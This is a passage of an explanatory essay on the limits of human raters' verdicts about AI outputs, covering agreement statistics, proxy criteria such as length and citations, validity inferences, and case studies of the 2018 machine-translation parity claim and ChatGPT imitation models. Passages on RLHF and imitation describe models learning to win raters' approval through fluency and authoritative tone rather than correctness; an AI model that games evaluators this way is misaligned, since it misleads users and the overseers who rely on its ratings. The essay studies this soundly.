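# Do human raters' verdicts on typical AI outputs show how a system will perform on untested cases?

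## What raters' verdicts would have to show

In human evaluation, people read an AI system's outputs and give verdicts on them. A verdict may be a score, an approval, or a preference for one output over another, and the raters may be paid crowdworkers, ordinary users or experts in the subject. Developers and researchers use these verdicts to rank systems, to decide whether a system is good enough to use, and to train new ones. They rely on people because much of what a language model writes, such as explanations, summaries and advice, can't be checked against an answer key. But most decisions about a system concern outputs that nobody has read yet, which the verdicts don't cover.

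Suppose a company draws 300 answers from its customer-service assistant, and two raters read and both approve every one. What can the company conclude about the assistant's next answer to a question much like the ones customers already ask? What can it conclude about an answer of a new kind, such as one about claims after the company starts selling insurance?

Both cases are untested, since no rater has examined the output. The insurance question also differs from the typical cases, which are the kinds that appear often in the rated sample. The company needs generalisation to predict the quality of the next ordinary answer, an inference from rated cases to others drawn in the same way. For the insurance answer it needs extrapolation, an inference to cases of a different kind or under different conditions.

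### Agreement

Reliability is the consistency of verdicts across raters, or across repeated ratings by the same rater. The plain percentage of agreement flatters it, because two people who approve most things will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own approval rate but ignored the content. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers, each approves 80, and they agree on 90. By chance, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

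Kappa is undefined for the company's 300 approvals, because when both raters approve everything, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The record would be the same whether the raters read every word or just clicked "approve" 300 times. To tell the difference, the company would have to include some bad answers among those it gives the raters.

Two raters can have a kappa of 1 and still both be wrong. Suppose they approve every fluent answer and reject every clumsy one. Of 100 answers, 80 are fluent, and 20 of those contain a factual error. The raters agree on all 100, so kappa is 1, but each has given 20 false approvals, verdicts that accept a defective output. Adding raters averages out carelessness and individual quirks but does not remove a mistake that all of them make.

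Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) recorded a small case of this in *Plausibility as Failure*. They asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators objected to the list, though all were academic researchers who knew the purpose of the experiment.

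Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, a position paper on labelling data for educational AI, warn that high agreement can hide shallow judgements, particularly among raters who share a bias or lack knowledge of the subject. But they also describe an experiment in which agreement and accuracy improved together. When raters compared two pupils' reading-comprehension answers instead of scoring each answer alone, a chance-corrected measure of agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy rose by 13%. The experimenters could not have detected the gain in accuracy from agreement alone, so they had to check the verdicts against gold labels, which are answers treated as correct.

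### What people go by when they judge AI text

A rater with two minutes to judge an answer about pension law will probably look at whether it reads well, covers the question, and cites anything. These are proxy criteria, features that raters use as signs of quality because the quality itself is hard to check. A criterion's adequacy is how closely it tracks the quality that matters in the cases where someone will rely on the verdict. A long list of references may be a fair sign of care in a student's essay but a poor one in text from a model that can generate references easily.

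Citations make a good test of raters' verdicts because a researcher can check whether they support the text. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous language models with web search, and voted for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. To see which features were associated with winning, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how likely one answer is to beat another, and included differences in length, citations and other features. Longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209) did better. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Both supporting citations (0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273) were associated with more votes.

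Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many citations may be better in ways that the model leaves out. Users may also be voting on how well an answer served their purpose, which only they know, rather than trying and failing to check its facts. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons again, they agreed with the user in 68% of the cases without a tie, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even so, an irrelevant citation doesn't support its claim, whatever the user's purpose.

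Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature seem harder to impress. On *SciArena* (2025), a comparable platform for such questions, users favoured citations that matched the claims they were attached to, and length counted for less (0.141). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, made by 102 researchers, using a regression that controlled for length and content. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points if it had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, and rose by 1.8 points if its sources were one standard deviation more diverse. Both effects had the same direction in a second set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators.

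So one group of raters can reward a feature that another mildly penalises. The two platforms differ in their users, questions and models, and the studies do not isolate which of these explains the disagreement. Whatever the cause, verdicts from general users may give the company a poor idea of what specialists would have approved.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that participants placed more confidence in an answer when its explanation was worded more confidently. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

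In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often people accept wrong answers. They showed 24 professionals 15 answers to critical-thinking questions, each with step-by-step reasoning and a conclusion, and asked whether each answer was correct. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had left the reasoning intact and planted an error in the conclusion. Participants' estimated accuracy on the correct answers was between 71% and 81%, depending on length. On the wrong ones it was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. The higher accuracy at medium length is weak evidence, because each length had only two or three wrong answers and one odd question could produce the difference. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong answers is wide at short and long lengths and would be hard to dismiss. A rater who tends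 to say "correct" will look accurate on correct answers but miss many of the errors in wrong ones.

Raters can do worse than that if the cases are hard enough. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an AI answer without explanation or sources agreed with it 67.2% of the time when it was right and 78.2% of the time when it was wrong. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, and they attributed the reversal to that choice, so these figures don't estimate how people judge AI answers in general. But the choice of questions could have had this effect only if the rate of false approvals depends on the case as well as the rater, so a rate measured on ordinary questions may not hold for difficult ones.

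Asking raters for separate scores on accuracy, relevance and style has limited value. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) reviewed two decades of machine translation research and found that raters' scores on different criteria tend to move together. When raters give a single overall preference, they tend to favor fluency over factual accuracy. Oliveira and colleagues found a similar problem over three rounds of ratings with four chatbots. Their evaluators confused correctness with depth and relevance with consistency, and took dense text with many references to be good. Asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and the French chatbot Le Chat wrote 386. Oliveira and colleagues judged that the extra length did not make the answer better, and that the evaluators did not always notice this. The study had only three evaluators, too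 few to show how common these mistakes are.

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, for instance against other sources online. This group may include people who check only occasionally, and their self-reports do not show how many errors they caught.

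### Three inferences

Validity is how far evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of raters' verdicts, so it has to be judged for each claim the company wants to make. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which involves much more than solving competition problems. The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence has to be.

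The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this into a method. As *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) summarizes it, Kane lays out a proposed use of test scores as a series of inferences, each of which has its own assumptions and needs its own support. Strong evidence for one part of the argument does not make up for weakness in another. For the company's assistant, three inferences need support.

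*Scoring* is the inference from a rater's verdict to the quality of the output the rater read. The company needs to know that approved answers are good. Agreement between raters cannot establish this, but a stronger test can, using gold labels, planted errors, or a slow check by an expert with access to the sources. The test has to include defective answers, since the participants in Friedman and colleagues' study would have seemed quite competent if they had seen only the eight correct ones.

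*Generalisation* is the inference from the rated answers to other answers of the same kind. It needs evidence that the company chose the 300 answers in a way that could have included every sort of answer in the daily traffic, in its usual proportion. If a manager picked them from a folder of tidy transcripts, the verdicts may all be correct and still apply only to the answers in that folder.

*Extrapolation* extends the verdicts to answers of another kind, such as the ones about insurance. Reynolds lists four common sources of support for this step. Evaluators can sample the new cases directly. They can vary features that might change the result, for example by rewording familiar questions or removing a document the assistant relies on. They can draw on background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter. They can also repeat the evaluation at a new site, with a new family of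 questions or in a later period, to see whether the old result holds. Reynolds does not include a bare assurance that the new cases are similar.

Errors in scoring carry over into any estimate based on the scores. If the raters approved fluent nonsense in the sample, even a perfect sampling scheme will give a precise estimate only of how often the assistant will produce text that raters approve, rather than how often that text will be correct.

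### What a clean sample can prove

The best argument for trusting the 300 verdicts is a good statistical one. Let *p* be the share of defective answers in the assistant's whole output. If the company draws *n* answers independently and at random, the probability that none is defective is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 answers, 3/*n* is 1%, so if none of them is defective, the company can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers are defective.

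If accurate raters check a random sample of an assistant's answers, their verdicts show how it performs on cases that nobody has examined. This inference requires no theory of how the assistant works, and it holds whether customers will ask ten thousand questions or ten million. Anyone who rejects it would also have to give up quality control in factories, which relies on the same reasoning.

The argument rests on these assumptions:

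- The raters are accurate. Raters who miss some defects loosen the bound, by an amount that depends on how many they miss.
- The company drew the answers at random from the same stream that it wants to describe.
- The draws are independent. Thirty conversations with ten near-identical answers each are closer to 30 observations than to 300.
- The assistant stays the same, and so does the mix of questions. A new model version, or a new product line, starts another count.
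- "Defective" means the same thing in the claim as it did to the raters. If they looked for wrong facts, the bound covers wrong facts and leaves out bad advice.

The bound also applies only to the average defect rate. Suppose that 0.5% of customers ask about a recalled product and the assistant gets every one of those answers wrong, but its overall defect rate is still under 1%. The bound holds, yet there is about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) that a random sample of 300 contains none of these questions, and the company would then miss the problem. If those errors are dangerous, an overall defect rate under 1% does not show that the assistant is safe.

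A defender of the method can reply to all this that the company could draw another sample. When the insurance questions start to arrive, the company can have raters check 300 of them. Reynolds would call this replacement, since direct evidence from the new setting takes the place of the old inference instead of extending it. This is often the wiser course, but the company must wait until the cases exist and have raters who can judge them.

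### Descriptions that fit every rated case

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic account of what goes wrong when nobody can sample the new cases. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defined something as "grue" if it is examined before a certain time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Before *t*, every examined emerald is grue as well as green, so the observations fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue equally well. But for an emerald first examined after *t*, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

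Most people's first reaction is that "grue" is a trick word nobody would reason with, but Goodman had difficulty saying why. His answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that it has a long record of successful use in past predictions, while "grue" has no such record. Other philosophers put more weight on background theory and on the causes that make things of a kind share their properties. Reynolds does not choose between these answers and has a more modest use for the puzzle. He defines *projectibility* as a matter of whether a particular extension from observed to unobserved cases is warranted, given a declared target and use. No evaluation result is therefore projectible in general, since it may support one extension and not another.

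In AI evaluation, the rival descriptions can be stated in ordinary words. Reynolds gives the example of a model that does well on a set of legal questions, each supplied with the texts needed to answer it. One could describe its success as general legal reasoning, as skill at answering legal questions from supplied texts, or as recognition of patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored item, but they lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. A larger sample of questions written the same way may never show which description is correct.

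The company faces the same choice. "The assistant gives correct answers" fits all 300 approvals. If the help pages covered all 300 questions, so does "the assistant gives correct answers where the help pages cover the question, and plausible inventions elsewhere". Which description is true hardly matters for tomorrow's ordinary questions, but it determines whether the assistant will give correct or invented answers about insurance, which no help page covers yet. Random sampling can't show which is true, because the bound of 3/*n* assumes that the next case comes from the same stream as the last, and the two descriptions differ only outside that stream. Someone has to think of the rival description and look for a case that would distinguish the two. Reynolds's paper sets out a step-by-step audit for doing this.

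Another rival hypothesis is that the assistant gives answers that raters approve, whether or not they are correct. If every fluent answer in the sample happened to be correct, raters who reward fluency would have given the same verdicts as raters who check facts, and the company could not tell from the verdicts which kind it had hired.

This rival has more support than "grue" had, because developers train for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs from a language model. Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each output a score, and the further one output's score is above another's, the more likely a rater is predicted to prefer it. The developers then adjust the language model until its outputs score highly. The procedure doesn't separate what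 raters value from what they mistake for it, so training can end up targeting a proxy criterion in the verdicts. Saphra and colleagues warn that preferences gathered without clear guidance put systematic errors into the models trained on them, and they trace language models' preference for fluency over factual accuracy to this source. A model might even learn to predict raters' verdicts instead of the facts. The reward model is also fitted to outputs that people compared, while training moves the language model towards outputs that nobody has compared. Developers who use RLHF are therefore already extrapolating from raters' verdicts before any customer uses the model.

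## Machine translation judged equal to professional translators

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The team based the claim on thousands of verdicts from bilingual raters, collected by the standard method at the time, and released its data (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). Later that year two groups of translation researchers had people judge the same translations in other ways and found that the professionals still did better.

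### How the tie came about

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for a system's translations of a test set and their scores for human translations of the same sentences. They added that a system at parity can still make errors, and might not reach parity in other languages or kinds of text.

The sentences came from the 2017 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where research groups submit systems for comparison. Each crowdworker saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Sentences appeared in random order, without the surrounding article. Because some raters are harsher than others, the researchers converted each person's scores into standard deviations above or below that person's average.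 They also added deliberately damaged translations and discarded the work of anyone who failed to notice them. This check catches careless raters, but it doesn't detect when attentive raters miss subtle errors.

In the main comparison, with at least 1,827 scores per system, Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5. The crowd detected larger differences. It gave Google Translate 54.1 and WMT's own human translations, which were known to contain errors, 62.1.

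The team ran six rounds of rating, three on the same sentences and three on new ones. Professional translators had a slightly higher standardised score in five of the six, but the difference was never statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the word "parity" suggests, because a test can miss a real difference that is small or hidden by noisy scores. To support a claim of equality, the team would have needed to decide beforehand how small a gap would be negligible, then show that the real gap was smaller.

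### Sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators, who had 13.7 years of experience on average. These raters saw the human and machine versions together and chose the better one or called a tie, rather than scoring one translation at a time. Four raters had the Chinese text and judged which version expressed its meaning better. (Translation researchers call this "adequacy", a narrower sense than the adequacy of a criterion.) Four others saw only the English and judged which version was better English. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles. After some exclusions, 208 verdicts on sentences and 200 on articles remained from each group.

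| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | p = 0.244 |
| Meaning | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | p < 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | p < 0.01 |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | p < 0.001 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which excludes ties and calculates the probability that fair coin flips would split the remaining verdicts at least this unevenly.

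When the professionals judged the meaning of single sentences, they showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations, just like Microsoft's crowdworkers. They preferred the human translations when they could read the whole article, so expertise alone wasn't enough to detect the difference.

One article was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine version called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences, so an English reader might think the article was about three apps. In another example, from *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a Hong Kong event is the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence,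 and only in English, has little reason to think the name is wrong.

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep a name consistent from one sentence to the next. Raters also judged sentences one at a time, so the test did not cover this part of a translator's job.

Microsoft's evaluation also left out fluency, asking its crowd only about accuracy. When Läubli and colleagues had raters judge fluency from the English alone, the raters preferred the human version even for single sentences. The result surprised the researchers, since fluency was supposed to be the main strength of the newer systems. They suggest that machine translations tend to be more literal, and that the raters judging meaning, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have been too lenient toward English that followed the Chinese closely.

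Agreement among these professionals was low, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. They read carefully, missing only 6 of 168 planted nonsense items. But they had no guidance on which errors mattered most, and they differed widely in how often they called ties, from none in 50 articles for one rater to 15 for another. Their pooled verdicts still showed a clear preference.

### Texts translated twice

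Half of the 2,001 test sentences were originally written in English. Translators working for WMT had put them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it should be easier for a machine to translate.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested this with five raters, who ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences and could see the neighbouring source sentences. The researchers converted the rankings into a score for each translation, with a higher score meaning that raters preferred it more often. On the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On the 204 originally written in English, Microsoft's scored slightly higher than the human translations, 1.06 to 0.77, but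 the difference was not significant.

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd raters. In their statistical model, the human translations scored about 5 points out of 100 higher than the machine translations on sentences originally written in Chinese, just short of significance (p = 0.06). When they modelled only those sentences, the difference was significant. The human translations had no lead on sentences originally written in English.

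This reanalysis separates the choice of texts from the choice of criterion, because it changed only the texts. The same raters scored isolated sentences on the same slider, and a gap appeared. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk used only Chinese originals but found no significant gap in meaning until raters read whole articles, though their 189 untied verdicts on sentences could easily be too few to detect a gap that shows up in thousands of scores. Microsoft's test therefore had two faults that rating more sentences from the same test set would not have fixed. In Kane's terms, the scoring problem was that a single sentence's accuracy score was weak evidence of a translation's quality, and the generalisation problem was that sentences originally written in English were a poor sample of Chinese news.

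Expertise made some difference too. Toral and colleagues' raters were two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who spoke both languages. On texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals agreed with one another more than the researchers did (kappa 0.254, against 0.130) and saw a wider gap between the human and Microsoft versions (1.05, against 0.38). The researchers' preference for the human version wasn't significant. Two professionals are too few to show how experts in general compare with non-experts, and the non-experts were not crowdworkers, so the result does not directly show how Microsoft's raters judged.

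In their 2020 paper, Läubli and colleagues counted translation errors. One of them, a bilingual speaker of Chinese and English, checked machine and professional translations of 150 sentences in context, without knowing which were which. Of the machine's sentences, 118 contained at least one error, compared with 81 of the professional's. Word-order errors appeared in 17 machine sentences and one human sentence.

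Parity also depends on the quality of the professional translation, so a company could reach it sooner by hiring a worse translator. Läubli and colleagues bought translations from a second agency, which edited them heavily to make the English read well and lost some of the meaning. These translations contained errors in 103 of the 150 sentences. When raters compared them with the machine's version for meaning, they showed no significant preference, even on whole articles (50% to 41%).

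A similar reversal followed for English-to-Czech translation. In WMT's 2018 evaluation, raters scored a machine system above the human translation, though the organisers warned against calling this parity. The next year, the organisers used only texts originally written in English and let raters see the surrounding document. Raters then scored the human translation significantly higher than the same system.

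### Marking errors instead of giving a score

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Professional translators annotated ten translations of each of two 2020 WMT test sets, English to German and Chinese to English. Two or three of the ten were human translations. The annotators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which the rater highlights each error in a passage and gives it a category and a severity.

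In their version, a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25, the worst possible score. Suppose a sentence announces the opening of the Python Cultural Festival. One translator marks the name as a major mistranslation (5), a phrase as awkward (1) and a comma as misplaced (0.1), for a total of 6.1. If two colleagues give the sentence 5 and 1, its final score is the average of the three, about 4.0.

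Under MQM, where lower scores are better, every human version beat every machine version in both language pairs. For English to German, the best machine score was 2.02 and the human scores were 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41. For Chinese to English, the best machine score was 5.03 and the human scores were 3.43 and 3.62.

WMT's own raters had ranked them very differently. They ranked one human translation from Chinese last of the nine versions they scored, and their ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. From English to German, the version they ranked last was a human translation made by rephrasing an earlier one as freely as possible. It came third under MQM, ahead of all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think this suggests that less expert raters favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

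Those rankings differ in more than the raters' expertise. WMT's crowdworkers for Chinese to English compared each translation with a human reference and did not see the Chinese source, while its German raters were a mixture of researchers and translators. Freitag and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers and professionals rate translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, and let both groups see the whole document. The professionals again ranked all the human translations above the machine ones. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and the two human translations second and seventh.

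Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the best available standard, which is open to question. The six annotators for Chinese to English differed in severity, with average scores from 3.50 to 6.27, but each marked all ten versions of a document, so a harsh annotator was harsh on every version. A different group of professionals, using the simple scale, ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Both groups might share a translator's preference for human translations, but MQM produces a list of marked errors that someone else can check.

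The annotations also show that, from English to German, human quality was steady across documents, while the machines came close to it on some and fell far behind on others. All the systems did badly on much the same documents, so a buyer could not have spotted the hard ones by looking for disagreement between systems. A good average score would be a poor guide to the next document if it were one of the hard ones.

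### When software tracked experts better than the crowd did

Developers can't pay for human ratings each time they change a system, so they also use automatic metrics, programs that score a translation, often by comparing it with a human one. Freitag and colleagues checked how well these metrics' rankings matched the MQM ranking, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

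Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Most of the metrics matched the MQM ranking better than WMT's human scores did. The metrics' average tau was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English.

Those averages cover only machine translations. When the researchers added human translations to the ranking, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16, because the human translations scored clearly higher on MQM but often not on the metrics. The metrics were useful for choosing between machine translation systems, but they would have been a poor test of whether any system translated as well as people.

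### How a good method stops working

Researchers had reasons to trust crowdworkers' ratings. The 2020 paper by Läubli and colleagues cites a 2009 study in which Chris Callison-Burch found the pooled verdicts of bilingual crowdworkers "very similar" to those of people who developed translation systems. In 2017 Yvette Graham and colleagues, working with translations from 2012, concluded that crowdworkers could evaluate systems if researchers controlled the quality of their work. Both studies may well have been right about the systems they used, but those systems were older and weaker, and the developers in Callison-Burch's comparison were not usually professional translators.

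The same raters could rank weak systems correctly and strong ones badly. For example, lay raters might notice a garbled sentence but miss a wrong technical term, while professionals would notice both.

- Old system A garbles 40% of sentences and gets a term wrong in another 20%. Old system B does so in 20% and 10%. Lay raters reject 40% of A's sentences and 20% of B's, and so rank B first, as a professional would.
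- New system C garbles 1% and gets a term wrong in another 20%. New system D also garbles 1% but gets terms wrong in only 5%. Lay raters reject 1% of each and report a tie, though a professional would reject 21% of C's sentences and 6% of D's.

The lay raters judge as well as they did before. Their criterion used to work because systems that garbled many sentences also made many subtler errors. Once developers have removed nearly all the garbling, the amount that remains barely predicts the other errors. If D garbled 2% of sentences instead of 1%, the lay raters would even prefer C.

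Microsoft's figures are consistent with this, since the crowd raters who couldn't distinguish its best system from a professional translator scored Google Translate about 15 points lower. The English-to-German scores that Freitag and colleagues collected on the 0–6 scale are also consistent with it. Crowd raters' averages for the ten versions ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while professional raters' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

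A tie between two strong systems can therefore mean that they are equally good or that they differ in ways the raters can't see. The early studies had validated crowd ratings for weak systems, so using them to judge strong ones was an extrapolation.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT has since changed both its texts and its raters. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers picked more complex source texts for that year's evaluation, supplied them as whole documents of several paragraphs, employed professional annotators, and used MQM for two language pairs.

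For the rest, they used error span annotation (ESA), in which the annotator marks the faulty parts of a translation and gives an overall score, so each can be checked against the other. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an automatic evaluation system, counts a segment as error-free only if it scores at least 85 and has no marked errors.

The organisers still trusted human verdicts more than automatic metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published early metric results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that these might favour systems that use re-ranking. Such a system produces several translations and uses an automatic measure of quality to pick one, so it may do well on similar metrics without translating better. The organisers said that the human ranking was more reliable and would replace the automatic one. WMT had responded to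 the crowd raters' poor performance in 2021 by improving its human evaluation, with metrics in a supporting role.

For 2026, WMT (2026) also planned to switch to contrastive evaluation, in which annotators judge several translations of the same text together. Comparison had already helped the raters in the experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe. WMT planned to collect human ratings for every system but to sample the weaker ones less and less as the evaluation went on, leaving annotators more time to compare closely matched systems. The texts would also come with instructions, and a translation that ignored them would count as faulty even if it was accurate.

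The organisers will present the results at a conference due on 28–29 October 2026. The gaps measured in 2018 and 2021 are for the systems of those years, so they can't show how far today's language models are from professional translators. The 2026 reference translations won't show this either. For the task of predicting human scores, WMT describes any references it supplies as machine output that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed. A system that tied with these references might still fall short of a professional who translated directly from the source.

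## Imitation models that crowdworkers rated level with ChatGPT

By early 2023, several groups had trained small, freely available language models to reproduce ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models the same way, and crowdworkers rated them similarly well. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers tested the models on questions with known answers.

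### Training on ChatGPT's answers

They started from three base models, which were trained to predict the text in a very large collection but not to act as assistants. The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Each example paired a user's message with ChatGPT's reply, and training made the model more likely to produce that reply, word by word. This procedure does not test whether the reply is true or whether the model knows the facts behind it.

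For broad imitation, meant to copy ChatGPT on every kind of request, they used public examples: about 50,000 conversations posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 replies from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. Their training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

### The verdicts

The raters were 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They lived in English-speaking countries, had completed at least 100 earlier tasks and had an approval rate of 95% or more. They were not selected for subject knowledge. For each of 255 new prompts, three raters compared ChatGPT's answer with an imitation model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called them equal. The result for each prompt was the majority verdict.

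Raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure combines wins and ties, so it could describe an even match or a clear lead for ChatGPT. ChatGPT won the other 30% or so of comparisons, while the imitation model would have won about 30% if 40% were ties, but only 10% if 60% were ties. Either way, raters saw no advantage for ChatGPT in most comparisons.

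Ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added imitation data but kept rising with the size of the base model. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings followed both patterns but favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the crowdworkers' did.

### Tests with known answers

The researchers next tested the models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions that software can mark. Natural Questions covers facts found in Wikipedia, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval consists of tasks that require writing short computer programs. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the study, added school maths problems and news summaries. Extra data for broad imitation improved scores on the exam questions, programming tasks and maths problems little or not at all, and sometimes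 lowered them.

In the table, fact scores are the percentage correct, and summary scores measure word overlap with a reference summary. Targeted imitation means training on ChatGPT's outputs for just the task being scored.

| Test | Base model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| Facts | LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |
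| Summaries | LLaMA 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
| Summaries | LLaMA 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, the larger LLaMA started 11 points behind ChatGPT, and broad imitation widened the gap to 16. Targeted imitation, using 6,000 short questions and answers, closed 7 of the original 11 points. Broad imitation improved the summaries, and for the smaller model it improved them nearly as much as targeted training did. The conference paper's statement that broad imitation helped on none of the benchmarks is therefore too strong.

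Some of the changes in scores on factual questions may come from the format of the answers. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, so "Frank Sinatra" could be marked correct and a full sentence naming him marked wrong. Training on chatty replies could therefore lower a model's score without making it forget anything, and training on 6,000 answers of a few words could raise it. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. But format can't explain the lack of progress on MMLU, where they took the answer letter with the highest probability under the model.

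A larger base model raised scores on all the benchmarks. The researchers think this is because a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which used perhaps a thousand times more text than fine-tuning, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. If the fine-tuning examples contain facts that the model never learned, they may even teach it to guess.

### What the models copied

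Gudibande and colleagues found that when ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after training on the full 150 million tokens. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt again, it gave a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers authoritative in tone before imitation training and 99% after the first 20 million tokens, and the share then stayed there. If raters were responding to tone, this levelling off would help explain why their ratings stopped rising, though the study didn't test this.

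The models also learned to follow instructions, where the base models had often gone off task, and their outputs became less toxic. Users want these improvements, and raters could see them more easily than they could judge factual accuracy.

One of the paper's examples is the question "How does actor critic improve over REINFORCE?" Both are reinforcement learning methods, in which a program learns from rewards. REINFORCE lets the program act, adds up the reward, and uses the total to make the actions it took more or less likely. These totals depend heavily on luck, which makes learning unstable. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect in a given situation. The program can then learn from whether an action turned out better than expected, which is a steadier signal. ChatGPT's answer covered this and was mostly correct.

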